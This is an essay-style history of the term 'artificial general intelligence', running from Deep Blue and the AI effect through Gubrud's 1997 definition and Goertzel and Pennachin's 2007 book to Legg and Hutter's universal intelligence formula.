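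Deep Blue relied heavily on its speed. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means examining about 1.8 billion positions (35 to the sixth power) without pruning. According to Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001), Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov about two. Deep Blue could therefore get through all 1.8 billion in about nine seconds. Kasparov would have needed about 29 years, so he must have been playing very differently.

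The rest of Deep Blue's strength came from its evaluation function, the formula that scored the final positions. It looked for about 8,000 patterns, such as exposed kings and blocked pawns, and assigned each a value. In slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, the designers listed chip speed as secondary. They wanted to put every evaluation term from the chess books onto a single chip, along with terms to cover the known weaknesses of computers. Each of the machine's 30 nodes had 16 of these chips. Deep Blue therefore combined brute-force search with the knowledge principle, using knowledge from chess books as DENDRAL had used knowledge from chemists.

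This is also why Deep Blue's skill did not transfer to other tasks. Its chips generated chess moves and scored chess positions, which is no use for playing draughts or diagnosing meningitis. Alpha-beta search does work for other games in which two players take turns and can see everything, but it needs a good evaluation function and a manageable number of moves. McCarthy, in a remark quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, said that chess programs rely on the limited branching of the game. A Go player has around 250 moves to choose from at each turn, so the same six-step search would take Deep Blue's hardware about two weeks per move, and Go positions are much harder to score. The first program to beat a top Go professional did so in 2016, and it had learned how to judge positions instead of relying on a formula written by people.

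Kasparov's skill at chess did not make him an expert at Go either, but he could have learned the rules in an afternoon and played a bad game by the evening, whereas Deep Blue could not have learned the game at all.

### The AI effect

The reaction to Deep Blue is a standard example of the AI effect, the tendency to stop regarding an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. People often quote a remark attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Reading printed characters and recognising speech were once central problems in AI, but most people stopped calling them AI once products could do them reliably.

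After the match, *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* (*BYTE*, 1997) granted that the program was skilful but stressed how far its makers had gone to make it fast. Fogel, Hays and colleagues (2004) wrote in *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program* that progress in computer chess had come mostly from faster hardware and software optimisation, rather than from anything one might call artificial intelligence.

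Defenders of AI complain that critics changed the standard after the fact. Three of the field's founders had named chess as the test almost forty years earlier, and critics decided that it had never mattered once a machine passed it. The complaint is fair when the critics' only reason is that they now understand how the program works. Every program is computation, so if understanding the mechanism disqualified it, no machine could ever count as intelligent, however wide its abilities.

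The reply is that chess had been a proxy for general abilities. People use such abilities to learn to play well, and Newell, Shaw and Simon assumed that a machine would need them too. So did McCarthy, who wrote in his reply to Lighthill that master-level play would require more than better search. He thought a program would have to recognise "chess ideas", split a position into smaller problems and combine the answers. He also lost a £250 bet on how much chess programs would improve by 1978. Deep Blue showed in 1997 that a machine could reach the top largely without the methods McCarthy described, and that evidence changed beliefs about what chess requires.

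The timing also counts against the complaint. Masters still beat chess programs easily when Lighthill wrote that the intelligence in the programs was human. At about the same time, McCarthy objected to newsletters that printed the scores of computer tournaments without analysing how the programs had chosen their moves. Newell was one of the people who had proposed chess as the test. Fourteen years before the match, in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (1983), he distinguished the tasks that AI systems had mastered from the functions that any intelligent system needs, such as acquiring knowledge, and called the two almost independent.

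A good way to tell whether critics are correcting a goalpost or just moving it is to ask whether they name something the machine cannot do. "It can't play draughts" is easy to check and would no longer apply if the machine learned draughts, whereas no improvement in the machine could answer "It's only calculation". By that standard, the reply is right about Deep Blue's lack of generality, but Deep Blue's performance was still a real achievement, whatever people call the method.

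The critics, however, had no better test to offer, and in 1997 there was no rating for breadth of ability comparable to a chess rating. An article in Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, had proposed chess as a measure of how far AI still was from its goals, partly because every tournament player has a numerical rating and a machine can earn one too.

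## Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper: the first known use of the term

The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about war. Mark Gubrud, who worked in the physics department of the University of Maryland, wrote it for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology, a meeting about engineering at the scale of molecules.

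American military planners were then talking about a "revolution in military affairs", in which precision weapons, satellites and stealth aircraft would win wars quickly and with few losses. Their evidence was the 1991 war against Iraq. Gubrud objected that Iraq had older weapons, fewer troops and no allies, so the war was weak evidence of how a fight between equals would go. He asked what would happen if several roughly equal powers acquired much more powerful technologies at about the same time, which he thought possible in the first few decades of the twenty-first century.

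### An arms race without people

Most of the paper is about assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Gubrud wrote that nobody was close to making one. But if an assembler could copy itself in fifteen minutes, a country could fill its territory with assemblers in hours and use them to make weapons, perhaps finishing the build-up in a day. A rival that started an hour late would be four doublings behind, with a sixteenth of the forces, until one side ran short of materials.

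Cold War strategists had two ideas of stability, and Gubrud argued that both would fail. An arms race is stable if rivals can match any extra effort, so that nobody gains by rushing, but with assemblers a delay of an hour could decide the outcome. A crisis is stable if striking first brings no real advantage, but the two sides' machines would crowd into the same oceans and orbits, close to their targets. An attacker that struck everywhere at once could do great damage before a warning, which cannot travel faster than light, could spread.

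Gubrud thought that deep shelters and huge numbers of interceptors could weaken a small nuclear arsenal, but he accepted that a large one ought to be a sufficient deterrent, and assemblers would make large arsenals easy to build. He doubted, however, that commanders would stay calm enough for deterrence to work. His conclusion therefore rests on a guess about how people behave under extreme pressure, as well as on the arithmetic of doubling.

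Gubrud turned to artificial intelligence late in the paper because he thought it could lead to the same danger without assemblers. In his view, people limited production and warfare more than materials or technology did. Even workers who believed that the enemy was evil got tired, made mistakes and went home, and people resisted being sent into senseless wars. Computers had multiplied what people could do, but "a general replacement for the human brain" had always been missing. With one, a government could have factories and armed forces that ran themselves and obeyed without delay. A fully automated production system could also build more of itself, though Gubrud expected this to be much slower than copying assemblers.

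This argument only works if the machines are general. Suppose narrow programs ran a country's mines, smelters and assembly lines while people still designed the weapons. Output would rise, but new designs would come only as fast as engineers could produce them, and engineers get tired and can refuse to work. Gubrud noted that computers had already replaced brains in many lines of work. Any essential job that still needed a person would hold back the rest.

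Gubrud thought the worst case was for human-equivalent AI and assemblers to arrive together, since the AI could speed up the design of assemblers, and assemblers could build far more powerful computers. His remedies were all political: inspections, a treaty against weapons in orbit, and eventually a single international security system.

### The definition clause by clause

Gubrud defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" in one sentence with three requirements. The first is that the systems "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", which describes the machine but not what it can do. He had some reason to think that computers would meet this requirement. Electronic components already passed signals a million times faster than neurons, and the roboticist Hans Moravec had extrapolated that computers would match brains at the same cost within a few decades.

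The requirement that a machine rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed is the weakest part of the definition. A supercomputer could be faster than a brain and only forecast the weather, just as Deep Blue was extremely fast and could only play chess. The requirement would also exclude a machine that was simpler than a brain but could do every job as well as a brain does.

The systems must also be able to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge". This requirement justifies the word "general". MYCIN reasoned only with knowledge about infections, which people had supplied. Gubrud's machine would have to gather its own knowledge, and not just on one subject. He also imagined a computer that could "conceptualize a problem" before solving it, a step people had always had to do for the General Problem Solver.

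Finally, the systems must be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Gubrud's examples were organising and running a mine or a factory, piloting an aircraft, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. These jobs have little in common, since a pilot has to react within seconds and the manager of a mine has to coordinate people and equipment over months. "Essentially" allows a few gaps, but a program that could do only one of these jobs would clearly not meet this condition.

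Gubrud's definition refers to work for which human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Read strictly, this excludes any job that a narrow program can already do. The test would then cover only jobs that narrow programs cannot yet do, which resembles the AI effect. Gubrud probably meant jobs that required human intelligence in 1997.

Gubrud wrote that the systems could be modelled on the brain but didn't have to be, and that they did not need to be "conscious" (the quotation marks are his) or have any other ability irrelevant to their use. His AGI therefore differs from strong AI in Searle's sense, and the threat from an army run by such systems would hardly depend on whether they understood what a battle was.

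Gubrud thought that even a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass people in practice, because it would never get tired, would have direct access to databases and fast calculation, and could be copied without each copy needing twenty years of education. He also thought that real AI systems would resemble people only roughly, and might develop in unexpected ways that bypassed human equivalence.

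### Usable, whether or not anyone uses it

After the definition, Gubrud added, "What matters is that such systems can be used to replace human brains". Because he wrote "can be used", a machine able to run any mine and plan any battle would meet the definition even if nobody used it, although the arms race would begin only when governments put such machines to work. Gubrud defined AGI by the work a system is able to do, not by its economic and military impact, though that impact was the subject of his paper and the reason he cared about AGI.

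Nilsson's employment test of 2005 works the same way, except that Nilsson considered paid jobs, while Gubrud considered industry and war. Gubrud's choice leaves out most of what teachers, nurses and artists do, but he had a good reason for it, since he wanted to know which machines could replace people in arms production. The choice would be harder to defend in a general account of intelligence, which he wasn't offering.

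Gubrud's remark about what matters also makes the rest of his definition look less essential. A thousand narrow programs that together covered every job in industry and war could replace human brains, and the arms race would be just as dangerous, but none of them would have general knowledge. Whether they would count as AGI depends on which part of the definition you think is decisive.

Gubrud later explained that he needed a word to distinguish what he meant from expert systems. Programs of this kind, such as MYCIN, encoded human knowledge but worked only in extremely narrow domains, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025). "Artificial intelligence" had come to include these programs, so the phrase no longer implied breadth.

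Steven Levy, a journalist at *WIRED*, has observed that Gubrud's definition matches today's common one if you drop its last clause, about industrial and military operations. This is true of definitions that stress breadth, but OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI by economically valuable work, which is closest to the clause Levy would drop. Hardly anyone now includes the requirement about the complexity and speed of the brain.

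In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) quote Gubrud's definition at length in a table that also includes Nilsson's and OpenAI's. They point out that OpenAI's definition, unlike several others, doesn't explicitly emphasise generality. Gubrud's covers both general knowledge and the jobs a machine could do. He needed both because only a general machine could replace people at every stage of the work.

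*Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a timeline, sorts definitions by whether they concern processes, generality, performance or impacts. It lists Gubrud's under generality and performance, which seems right. But it lists Nilsson's test under performance and impacts, although that test, like Gubrud's definition, doesn't require any change in the world. The reason may be that the timeline's quotation from Gubrud leaves out the words "industrial or military", so his standard seems to cover operations of any kind.

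### Who used the term first

According to the same timeline, the AI community did not notice Gubrud's paper. That isn't surprising, since he wrote it for people interested in nanotechnology. He used "artificial general intelligence" in the abstract but mostly wrote "artificial intelligence" elsewhere, and the definition comes after a long discussion of assemblers, missiles and submarines. He also warned about a technology without proposing a way to build it, so an AI researcher who came across the paper would have found no method to try.

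Around 2002 Ben Goertzel was looking for a title for a book he was editing, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence" independently of Gubrud. The term spread from there. Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper a few years later. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he said Gubrud had used the term "in passing" in an article about future technologies. AI was indeed a small part of the paper, but Gubrud defined the term with some care.

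The two men had been working near each other in Maryland without meeting. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, dates their first meeting to the second AGI conference, in 2010, but in the interview he placed it at AGI-09 in Washington, D.C. The earlier date is probably right, because the conferences took place every year starting in 2008, so the second was in 2009.

Goertzel did more than anyone to publicize Gubrud's earlier use of the term. People had been asking Goertzel whether he invented it. In the 2011 post he answered "not quite!", credited Gubrud with the 1997 use, and asked readers to tell him about any earlier one. Scientific American still credited Gubrud in 2025, adding that the term became popular in the 2000s.

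Other accounts date the term differently. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) credits it to Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss in 2002. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the term dates from the mid-twentieth century and at first meant a computer that could do any human task, including physical ones such as fixing a car. That date fits "artificial intelligence", which McCarthy and his colleagues used in their 1955 proposal, much better than it fits AGI. The description doesn't match Gubrud's definition either, since he wanted machines to replace brains and did not require them to do physical work.

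An earlier use could still turn up. McCarthy wrote about a general artificial intelligence in 1971, using the same words in a different order, and the three words are common enough that someone else could have put them together before 1997. On present evidence, Gubrud was the first to use and define the phrase, but the term people use today comes from Goertzel's book.

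## The 2007 book "Artificial General Intelligence": how the term was chosen and spread

Gubrud defined his term in a paper about war, and AI researchers overlooked it. The same three words came into use through a book about how to build thinking machines. Its editors, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, had worked together at Webmind, a startup that Goertzel founded in the late 1990s to raise a sort of artificial infant mind on the early internet. Webmind later went out of business. Around 2001, several researchers who wanted to return to AI's original goal agreed to write a book together, and Goertzel and Pennachin gave it the working title "Real AI".

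### From "Real AI" to "Artificial General Intelligence"

Goertzel thought "Real AI" was too controversial, presumably because it implies that other AI isn't real. In about 2002 he emailed friends to ask for alternatives, and Shane Legg, another former Webmind employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel wrote in his 2011 post that he didn't love the phrase but soon decided it was better than the other suggestions.

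The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for nearly the same idea, but Goertzel and Pennachin had two objections to the term. Philosophers already used it in Searle's sense, for a claim about minds. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", also seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built existing systems, and inaccurate, since Deep Blue was a strong chess player. Kurzweil instead contrasted "strong AI" with "narrow AI", but "strong" describes power and "narrow" describes breadth. The book kept "narrow AI" as the opposite of its new term.

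Goertzel liked the new name's obvious link with "AI" and its echo of *g*, the general factor in psychology. He also criticized each of its three words, because he thought that "artificial" suggests a tool, that no real intelligence is totally general, and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence is. The echo of *g* had drawbacks too, since *g* is not the same as a wide range of abilities, and the book's introduction calls *g* "quite controversial".

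Accounts differ on who coined the term. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* credits Peter Voss alongside Goertzel and Legg, and describes all three as the book's authors. But Legg wrote none of the twelve chapters in Goertzel and Pennachin (2007). In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) also wrongly describes Legg as an author, and recalls that Voss and another contributor, Pei Wang, took part in the discussion about the title. These accounts are compatible if several people discussed the title and Legg suggested the term.

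*Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (Goertzel, 2026) is harder to reconcile with these accounts, since Goertzel writes there that he "first coined" the term twenty years earlier. His 2011 account is more credible because he credited someone else, and Legg has also described suggesting the term to him.

In both 2011 and 2023, Goertzel dated *Artificial General Intelligence*, his book with Pennachin, to 2005. But its publisher, Springer, dates the hardcover to 30 November 2006 and the e-book to January 2007, with a 2007 copyright. The name was therefore more than four years old when the book came out.

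### What the book meant by the term

In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that they were naming the research they had collected, which had never had a name. They thought its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term set it apart. Legg, who had thought of the term in a similar way, later told a journalist that he had no especially clear definition in mind and meant "a field of study, rather than an artifact". So the name was mainly for a kind of research, identified by its goal, whereas Gubrud had used it for a kind of machine.

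The introduction does describe the machine. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a program that could solve many complex problems in many domains and control itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". They contrasted it with narrow AI, such as programs that diagnose disease or drive a car. The worries and feelings are odd, because nothing else in their account depends on them. A few pages later they argue that intelligence concerns what a system does and not how it works inside, and feelings do not appear among the five abilities that they think an AGI should have:

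1. It can solve general problems without restriction to one domain, in the sense that a person can.
2. Most probably, it can solve problems in particular domains and contexts especially efficiently.
3. It can use its general and specialised abilities together in a unified way.
4. It can learn from its environment, from other intelligent systems and from teachers.
5. It can get better at new types of problem as it gains experience with them.

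Deep Blue was efficient in one domain but had none of the other abilities. Pennachin and Goertzel required specialised skill of a general intelligence because they took people as their model, and they thought human intelligence was "not all that general". Much of it serves the situations in which people evolved, such as seeing, moving and dealing with each other. Most people are bad at estimating probabilities in the abstract but do much better when the same problem concerns a familiar social situation. Someone with a logical mind and poor social sense could still work out a social problem, but only slowly.

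Pennachin and Goertzel guessed that any AGI with limited computing resources would have similar specialities. They admitted that their list might be too closely based on humans, and that a machine might be so good at general reasoning that it needed no special skills.

Their list does not mention jobs, money or weapons, so a machine could have all five abilities without anyone using it. This definition is more purely about capability than Gubrud's, which was based on the industrial and military work a machine could do. It is also vaguer, because "in the same sense that a human can" doesn't specify how many domains a system must handle or how well.

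The list is based on a definition from Goertzel's earlier work, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. Chess counts for little under this definition because a few kinds of piece on 64 squares, moving under fixed rules, are much more predictable than a street or a kitchen. Pennachin and Goertzel conceded that the definition is subjective, because someone has to decide what is complex. They wrote that our world might seem as predictable as chess to a creature used to living inside stars. Legg and Hutter tried to replace that judgement with a formula in their work on universal intelligence, published in the same period.

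The contributors did not all accept this definition, and the editors did not ask them to. Pei Wang thought that intelligence means adapting to an environment despite having insufficient knowledge and resources. In his view, an intelligent system has limited computing power, faces tasks that can arrive at any moment with deadlines, and has to guess when it can't be certain. AIXI, a theoretical design by Marcus Hutter that assumes infinite computing power, is therefore not intelligent at all by Wang's definition, though it is one of the two most intelligent programs in the book by the editors' definition.

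Pennachin and Goertzel responded by separating intelligence from "efficient intelligence", which means achieving intelligence with severely limited resources. If one program scores 500 on an IQ test for computers but needs 5,000 machines, and another scores 100 on a single machine, the first has more intelligence and the second has more efficient intelligence.

They also thought that passing Turing's imitation game would be enough to show general intelligence, but that a generally intelligent machine could still fail. A program without a human body can hardly be expected to chat convincingly about having the flu. People would likewise fail to pass for a pocket calculator, because they would take too long to answer.

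### Would solving the parts solve the whole?

Most AI researchers at the time worked on separate problems, and many assumed that the solutions would eventually add up to a general intelligence. Pennachin and Goertzel argued that this work helped, but less than people supposed, because the best way to build one aspect of a mind on its own is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole.

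One team might build a program that names the objects in a photograph, and another might build one that plans how to move furniture. The first program does its job well if it outputs "sofa". The planner needs to know how wide the sofa is, whether it will bend and what is behind it, but naming the sofa doesn't require working any of this out. Connecting the two programs would not help much, because at least one would need rebuilding.

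The editors' own evidence came mainly from Novamente, the system they were developing. When they tried to combine ideas from several branches of AI, they had to "reinvent" most of them. They concluded that plugging modules together would not work, and that a general system needs a single framework for all its knowledge. Novamente had not shown general intelligence, though, so this experience is evidence that integration was hard, but not that their approach would succeed. They conceded that none of the approaches in the book had been "terribly successful yet".

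Goertzel later called this position the "core AGI hypothesis". It holds that building systems with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is qualitatively different from building narrower ones. If so, a collection of specialist programs with a switch to choose between them, an arrangement Ernst and Newell had discussed, would never amount to AGI. In their *Introduction* to a later collection on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel report that most AGI researchers agree.

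Wang and Goertzel also quote the opposing view from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which welcomed a field that built on existing theories, relied on rigorous theorems and experiments, and tackled real applications instead of toy ones. Wang and Goertzel valued those results but thought that accumulating them had brought no clear progress towards general-purpose systems. Both views could be right, since researchers can become more rigorous while neglecting their field's original goal.

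Pennachin and Goertzel did count some earlier projects as attempts at the whole problem, starting with the General Problem Solver. They gave a different reason for the disappointing result each time:

- **Cyc** was Doug Lenat's project, begun in the mid-1980s, to write down all of human common sense as logical formulas. Trained staff typed the knowledge in. Lenat's group regarded this as the largest part of building an AGI, but Pennachin and Goertzel thought such knowledge "just scratches the surface" of what a mind needs.
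- **Soar** was Allen Newell's successor to the ideas behind GPS, and part of his search for a unified theory of human cognition. It had once seemed to be aiming at human-level AGI, according to Pennachin and Goertzel, but had become a tool for testing theories in limited domains. They thought it lacked real autonomy.
- **The Fifth Generation project** was a Japanese effort of the 1980s to put all the pieces together in a new kind of computer. They thought it was doomed because its engineers had no underlying theory of mind.

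They complained that researchers had wrongly concluded from the Fifth Generation project that trying to build a complete mind is a mistake, rather than that it takes a sound theory. But nobody had succeeded with a sound theory either, so researchers who gave up on the whole problem had a reasonable case.

Because the approaches in the book contradicted one another, Pennachin and Goertzel expected a good share of the contributors to be wrong on important points. They also allowed that AGI might come from methods unrelated to any in the book. They noted that neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, had inspired fewer direct attempts at AGI than other approaches, though the large language models that companies now describe as AGI are neural networks.

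### How a research community formed

Some of the book's contributors met other researchers at a workshop in Washington, D.C., on 20 and 21 May 2006, about six months before the hardcover appeared. Goertzel and Wang published the proceedings as *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). An annual conference began in 2008, although Goertzel sometimes dates the series from the 2006 workshop.

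In MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?* (2025), a sceptical article that compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory, Goertzel said that the book on its own might have "just come and gone". The conference was held every year and drew more students each time. The organisers often scheduled it alongside the large academic AI meetings, where other researchers could easily drop in. The community also gained a journal, in which the survey *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014) described a broad community that had taken up the field's original ambitions.

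Early AGI researchers remember being unpopular. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s people thought you were "a nutcase" if you even talked about building real thinking machines. Legg said that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put you on "the lunatic fringe", and that he and his colleagues still met a lot of eye-rolling at conferences when they started DeepMind in 2010. Former outsiders may exaggerate how badly they were treated, but Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, told MIT Technology Review that he had thought the idea was loony.

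In the book, Pennachin and Goertzel complained that colleagues treated AGI like a perpetual motion machine. They replied that well-established physical laws rule out perpetual motion, while no known science rules out AGI. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AGI is impossible, but it doesn't address the more common worry that nobody knew how to build it and that working on it would waste a career.

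The stigma began to fade in the 2000s. *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang's Temple University guide, lists optimistic books published between 2005 and 2007 by Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and others, and describes human-level AI as by then "less taboo (though still far from popular)". Legg took the term to DeepMind, which Goertzel believes was the first mainstream company to talk about AGI.

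Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the book's last chapter, warned that AGI could be catastrophic. He is credited with introducing DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, an early investor in the company who later helped set up OpenAI. Goertzel also credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which was widely read in the technology industry. Goertzel admitted that he has little idea how the process really worked, and his list looks a little too neat, since it consists mostly of people he knew.

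The community still exists. In September 2026, the heads of two technology companies suggested that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither had given a definition or a test, and compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. The criticism was fair, though the field's founders had also started without an agreed definition.

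### "Human-level AI"

Some of AI's founders wanted much the same thing under another name. McCarthy, who had written in 1971 of a machine able to solve any problem a human can, called a 2007 article *From here to human-level AI*. Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", a list that includes physical skills. Thirty years later he complained that the field had only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Goertzel and Pennachin opened their preface with that complaint.

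Unlike "general," "human-level" sets a standard of performance. Wang and Goertzel describe general intelligence as a capacity that works in various environments, though not necessarily all, and whose solutions need not be perfect. A machine could meet that description and still be far less capable than a person. Their collection includes a proposal by Sam Adams and Steve Burbeck to climb a "ladder of intelligence" that starts well below humans, with comparisons to the octopus.

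"Human-level" can also mislead by understating a machine's abilities. Goertzel pointed out in 2023 that computers already far exceed people at some tasks. By the time a machine matches people at everything, it will be vastly better than them at many things, so "human-level" would be a strange name for it. He proposed "human-capable AGI" for a system at least as good as people in every major aspect of human intelligence. Few people have adopted the phrase, but it makes clear that matching people is a minimum.

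### Is any intelligence general?

Goertzel agrees that no real intelligence is totally general. Any system with finite time and memory will learn some things far more easily than others and will be hopelessly slow at some tasks. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, went further in late 2025, saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which only appears general. People rarely think about problems they can't formulate, so their own intelligence is likely to look general to them.

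Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and accused him of confusing two categories. Goertzel's 2011 post already contained an answer, which is that generality comes in degrees. Koalas live almost entirely on eucalyptus leaves, while pigs eat nearly anything, so pigs have a much wider diet even though they can't eat gravel. Similarly, a person who can learn chess, Go and plumbing has a wider range than Deep Blue, even if there are things the person can't learn.

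LeCun's point is a stronger objection to using people as the standard for generality. If human intelligence is a particular set of specialities, then a machine with a different set is neither more nor less general than a person in any simple sense. Goertzel notes that animal psychologists cannot even settle whether cats or dogs are smarter.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, adds that abilities can interfere with one another. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their fast-changing minds make them poor long-term planners. She concludes that general intelligence doesn't exist and that AGI is "a very good marketing slogan". Her example is evidence of trade-offs, which the book had also expected in any system with limited resources, but it does not show that all minds have an equally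 wide range of abilities.

If generality comes in degrees, the contrast between AGI and narrow AI is less sharp. Goertzel considered an AI narrow if people usually had to reprogram it after a small change in its task, as the designers of GPS-2-2 did for each new subject. Chatbots do not fit this description. In 2023 he still classed them as narrow, arguing that their abilities come from what is on the internet, but he conceded that this range is wider than any one person's and suggested "closed-scope" as a better word. By January 2026, however, he expected AI to contribute that year to mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, which is hard to reconcile with a scope limited to existing human knowledge.

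### Did the name insult everyone else?

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology who was doing AI research when the term appeared, remembers it as "a pejorative". In her view, it arbitrarily split the field into people doing meaningful work towards a machine that could do everything and people whose limited goals were supposedly frivolous. She points out that some of those limited goals, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped the whole field advance.

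Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, sees the term as an attempt to return to the field's original goal after projects like Deep Blue had drawn attention to single tasks. Goertzel and Pennachin also tried to be polite, rejecting both "Real AI" and a term that would have implied everyone else's work was "weak". They also had little power to hurt anyone at a time when colleagues laughed at their work.

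But Bryson is right about the tone. The preface contrasts AGI with "run-of-the-mill" research and puts "artificial intelligence" in quotation marks when referring to everyone else's work. The introduction ends its survey of past projects by saying that AGI, not narrow AI, should be the field's main focus.

The distinction between the machines is sound because it matters a great deal whether a program can take on a new task by itself or needs someone to rebuild it. Sorting researchers by their intentions was a worse idea. Lenat and Newell set out to build AGI directly, but Lenat produced a useful database and Newell a tool for psychologists. Meanwhile, some of the people teaching computers to play games were doing more for general intelligence than they got credit for.

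## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence: a formula for success across many goals

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, worked with Marcus Hutter on a definition of intelligence that, unlike Goertzel's, would not need a judge to decide what is complex. Their formula in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives any system, from a fly to a chess computer, a single number for its intelligence.

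An IQ score would not work as a measure of machine intelligence, because it compares a person with a population, and the population of machines changes with every new model. Tests written for people are also based on the assumption that the test-taker is not a bundle of separate programs, one for each type of question, but a machine could be.

Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists. All ten describe an individual dealing with its surroundings and succeeding at something, and most stress learning or adapting, which matters only if the surroundings can be unpredictable. Legg and Hutter condensed these ideas into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They deliberately left out reasoning, memory and language, which people use to succeed, because a machine might succeed by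 using other abilities.

The most common objection Legg and Hutter heard at conferences was that the idea of an equation for intelligence was obviously wrong. One of them chased a critic out of the building and down the street to ask why.

### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, a dog or a person pressing keys. The environment is the setting that responds to those actions. They take turns, with the environment sending an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent then choosing its next action.

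One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a guessing game. The player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the guess is its action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so always guessing "one" earns an average, or expected value, of 50 cents a round, and always guessing "two" earns 25. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

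When rewards are added up over time, which of two agents scores higher can depend on when the count stops. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a turn, while another spends 80 turns exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 a turn. After 100 turns the first agent is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second is ahead by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter did not want to pick a time limit, so they admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Rewards must then eventually shrink or stop, and their timing in each environment determines how much an agent gains by being patient.

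### Why simple environments count for more

Legg and Hutter took the "wide range" of environments in their definition to mean every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to the simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

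Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. A test-taker who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is expected to continue it with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next number is 58, which would be marked wrong.

To measure simplicity, they used Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a high K, because no program much shorter than the record itself will reproduce it. The K of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The whole formula is:

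Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward the agent collects there. The formula multiplies this expected reward by the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), and sums the results over all environments (Σ) to give the agent's universal intelligence, Υ.

Suppose there were only three environments, A, B and C, and two agents, a specialist and a generalist. The specialist does perfectly in A but earns no reward in B or C, while the generalist does fairly well in all three.

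| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **0.25** | **about 0.244** |

The specialist wins narrowly, but only because its one skill is in the simplest environment. If it had specialised in C, it would have scored about 0.03.

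### From Deep Blue to AIXI

Deep Blue is like a specialist in C, but much worse off. If the shortest program for the rules of chess took 1,000 bits, about 125 typed characters, the weight of chess would be a decimal point followed by some 300 zeros and then a 9, so playing it brilliantly would add almost nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter compared Deep Blue with a crude program that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation and tries a random action one time in ten. The crude program is hopeless at chess, but it scores higher because it learns simple regularities in a huge number of environments.

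The crude program cannot plan. In another of their examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward every turn, or climb up for no reward and get a larger one on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward usually rests, though climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for two turns. An agent that looks two turns ahead climbs, and also scores higher on the formula.

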